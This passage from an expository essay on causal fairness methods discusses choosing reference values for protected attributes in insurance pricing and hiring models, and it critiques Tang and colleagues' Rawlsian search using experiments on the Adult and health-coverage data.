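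With the natural weights, however, the predicted total falls to 110.8 claims, while the portfolio produced 112, so the insurer would charge too little overall. Lindholm and colleagues show that a weight of 48.3% on women removes the shortfall. With two groups, no other weight does. The insurer therefore has a definite reason to choose this weight, because premiums must cover claims.

With more than two groups, many sets of weights make the prices cover the claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest taking the set closest to the actual proportions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). This applies minimal deviation to the weights. They also consider adding the same amount to every price or raising all prices by the same percentage, and say no correction is canonical. In a larger simulated portfolio the choice hardly mattered, because the shortfall was only 0.2% and changing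 women's weight from 45.1% to 45.6% removed it.

Later work narrows the choice by adding criteria. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) derives pricing rules that it describes as unique. To handle several protected attributes, it uses a barycentre, a kind of average of probability distributions. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), Araiza Iturria and colleagues have applied path-specific counterfactual fairness to premiums, which lets an insurer treat separate causal pathways differently.

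These arguments only partly apply to hiring. A company whose scores determine pay could choose weights that keep the total wage bill unchanged, but a company with one job to fill has no such total to match. If it uses the natural weights, the result depends on who else applies. In the example with the interaction, P scores 2.2 and Q scores 2.1 if 60% of applicants are men, but P scores 1.8 and Q scores 1.9 if 40% are. Q could lose the job to P because a few more men applied, even though nothing about P, Q or the managers' ratings had changed. The company could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for instance at one half each, but it would need to justify that choice.

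The data also limit which values make sense. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records whether a customer attended a girls' college. No man has attended one, so the insurer has no data on what such a man would cost and has to put all the weight on women. If it also records boys' colleges, no set of weights works for everyone, and the insurer has to drop the variable or extrapolate. Similarly, a company that feeds an unusual combination of values into a flexible model may get a score that has little support in the data.

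### Searching for the most beneficial values

Tang and colleagues choose reference values on moral grounds, using Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. They fit the equations, fix the inputs to unfair links at the reference values, and recompute everything downstream. Applying Rawls's principle adds a search for those values.

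Suppose the company in the original hiring example objects to the links from sex to qualifications and from sex to the rating. Each link has its own reference value, so sex can be r₁ in the equation for qualifications and r₂ in the equation for the rating. Each applicant's qualifications become 2r₁ + C, and the score becomes 2r₁ + r₂ + 2C. The company then chooses the values that give the least advantaged group the highest average score. If that group is women, the company sets both values to 1, and each applicant's score is 3 + 2C.

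This formula ranks applicants in the same order as 1.5 + 2C but scores each of them 1.5 points higher. Its average score is 3, which is the average rating the managers gave men.

With two links and two possible values, the company can try all four combinations. For larger problems, Tang and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse combination so it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. The company doesn't have to retrain anything if it changes its mind about which links are unfair or who is least advantaged.

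The algorithm uses reference values only as a fallback. If the company knows how a faulty mechanism ought to work, it can correct the equation directly. In the example with the interaction, later job performance might show that a point of qualifications is worth 2 points of rating for everyone. The company would then know that its managers had undervalued women's qualifications and could set the weight to 2 without appealing to Rawls.

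Tang and colleagues tested the search on the Adult data, where predicting an income above $50,000 counts as approval. They treated women as the least advantaged group. The table gives the change in approval rates, in percentage points, compared with a model without fairness constraints. "Low" and "high" refer to a person's actual income.

| Disabled links | Values entered | Women, low | Women, high | Men, low | Men, high |
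|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | male | +0.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Also marital status → income | female, married | +38.7 | +44.9 | +32.3 | +26.9 |
| Also marital status → work | female, married, married | +39.1 | +44.2 | +32.8 | +27.1 |
| Also marital status → education | male, married, married, single | +48.3 | +42.6 | +46.3 | +29.8 |

Disabling the direct link from sex made little difference, but treating everyone as married changed the results greatly. Chiappa and Gillam's method of correcting the mediators lowered the already low approval rate of women with low incomes.

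The best value for sex switches from male to female when everyone counts as married, and back to male when the search can also change education. In an additive model, the best value for sex would be the same in every row, so the fitted equations probably contain interactions. The switches could also occur because a random search missed the best combination. Tang and colleagues conclude that helping women does not always mean treating them as men. This correctly describes the model, but the conclusion depends on which other links the company has disabled.

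In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues predicted which people under 65 with incomes of at most $30,000 had public health coverage in 2021. They defined the least advantaged as those with a disability or a difficulty with vision, hearing or cognition. They used the same causal graph and the same list of unfair links in three states, but the search returned different values across the states. The table shows most of these values.

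| Disabled link | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | male | female | male |
| Race → income | some other race | white | white |
| Marital status → income | married | separated | divorced |
| Education → coverage | grade 5 | grade 7 | grade 5 |
| Disability → employment | with | with | without |
| Vision difficulty → employment | without | with | with |
| Hearing difficulty → employment | without | without | without |
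| Cognitive difficulty → employment | with | with | with |

We should expect some variation because the states have different populations and coverage rules. But the search returns the best combination it finds even if another is almost as good, so a switch from "separated" to "divorced" may mean little. A state agency would also struggle to explain to a resident why it had scored her as divorced.

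Tang and colleagues read the last two rows as evidence that the process discriminates more severely against people with hearing difficulties than against people with cognitive ones. But the search looks for whatever raises predicted coverage and doesn't measure discrimination. Public coverage in the United States is partly for people with low incomes, so entering a cognitive difficulty may raise the predicted chance of coverage simply by lowering a person's predicted chance of having a job.

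### Does the difference principle justify these values?

When the data cannot show whether managers gave men too much credit or women too little, someone has to bear the risk of a wrong guess. The rule seems fair because it resolves the doubt in favor of the people the unfair link has harmed. It also answers the complaint that the choice among models is arbitrary, because it gives a reason for the choice that an auditor can check.

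Tang and colleagues set out to make the link ineffective, but using the most favorable value does not necessarily do that. If marital status had no effect on income, people would not necessarily all earn what married people earn now. Some would presumably earn more than they do now and others less. A model that enters "married" for everyone describes a world in which marital status still affects income and everyone gets the benefit of being married.

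The search counts every added approval as a gain, even a mistaken one. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data have low incomes ($50,000 or less), so when the search treats everyone as female and married, at least two thirds of the added approvals go to low-income people. Adding the link to education raised approvals of low-income women by another 9 points and lowered those of high-income women by nearly 2.

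Tang and colleagues could reply that recorded incomes result from an unfair process, so a prediction that matches them isn't necessarily right. This is a good reply if the prediction represents what someone deserves to be paid. It is much weaker if a bank uses the prediction to decide who can repay a loan, because borrowers repay out of their actual income. Rawls's principle concerns people's real prospects, and defaulting on a loan makes those prospects worse.

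In an additive model, the search picks whichever value adds most to the score, and everyone gains the same amount. The gap between women and men therefore stays the same. The difference principle is about which inequalities to allow, so it is odd to invoke it for a change that leaves every inequality between applicants in place.

If the number of places is fixed, raising everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change who gets a place. With an interaction, scores rise by different amounts, and some people can lose their places. In the earlier example, treating everyone as a man gives women the highest average score as long as their qualifications average more than −1, so the search would enter 1. Q's score then rises from 1.5 to 2.5, but P's rises from 1 to 3, and Q, whom the rule was meant to help, loses a job that she would have had if the company had entered 0.

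The company could repair this by maximising the number of women it hires instead of their average score. It would then enter 0 for P and Q. But each place this rule gives to a woman is one that someone else loses, so the company has to compare their claims. The difference principle allows losses to people who are better off, but an applicant's sex is weak evidence of how well off they are. Tang and colleagues point out that their method can use a more precise definition of the least advantaged, as it did in the experiment on health coverage. To rely on Rawls, a company would need such a definition, and probably information about applicants that it doesn't normally collect.

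### The people whom every model rejects

Tang and colleagues also offer evidence that existing causal constraints violate the difference principle. In the simulation where they looked for people who got the same decision from every model, the disadvantaged group was 40% of the population. When a favorable decision required a score above 0.6, this group made up 43.9% of those whom all four models rejected. With the threshold at 0.3, it made up only 33.3% of those whom all four accepted.

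The published shares also give rates within each group. At the higher threshold, all four models rejected about 73% of the disadvantaged group and 63% of everyone else. At the lower threshold, they all accepted 68% and 91%, respectively. These gaps are substantial, but they don't establish that the constraints failed.

One reason is that the constraints allow the protected attribute to affect the outcome along A→L→Y. Every model can pass that effect on, and it can produce the same pattern even if the forbidden effect is zero. In the original hiring example, suppose the company forbids only the direct link and uses 0.5 + C + M, with C and U normal and of variance 1. Men still score 2 points higher on average through qualifications. If the company accepts the top half of applicants, women are half of the applicants but 67% of those rejected. Changing the reference value for the direct link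 would not alter that figure. Someone who finds the figure unacceptable has a reason to forbid the path through qualifications, which is a separate decision from choosing a reference value.

The comparison also uses the wrong standard for the difference principle. It measures a group's share of rejections against its share of the population, which is close to demographic parity. Under Rawls's principle, an arrangement is unjust if another feasible one would leave the worst-off better off. To show a violation, Tang and colleagues would have to produce such an alternative with the same number of favorable decisions. Their own method would not remove the gap by itself, because it leaves neutral links such as A→L in place.
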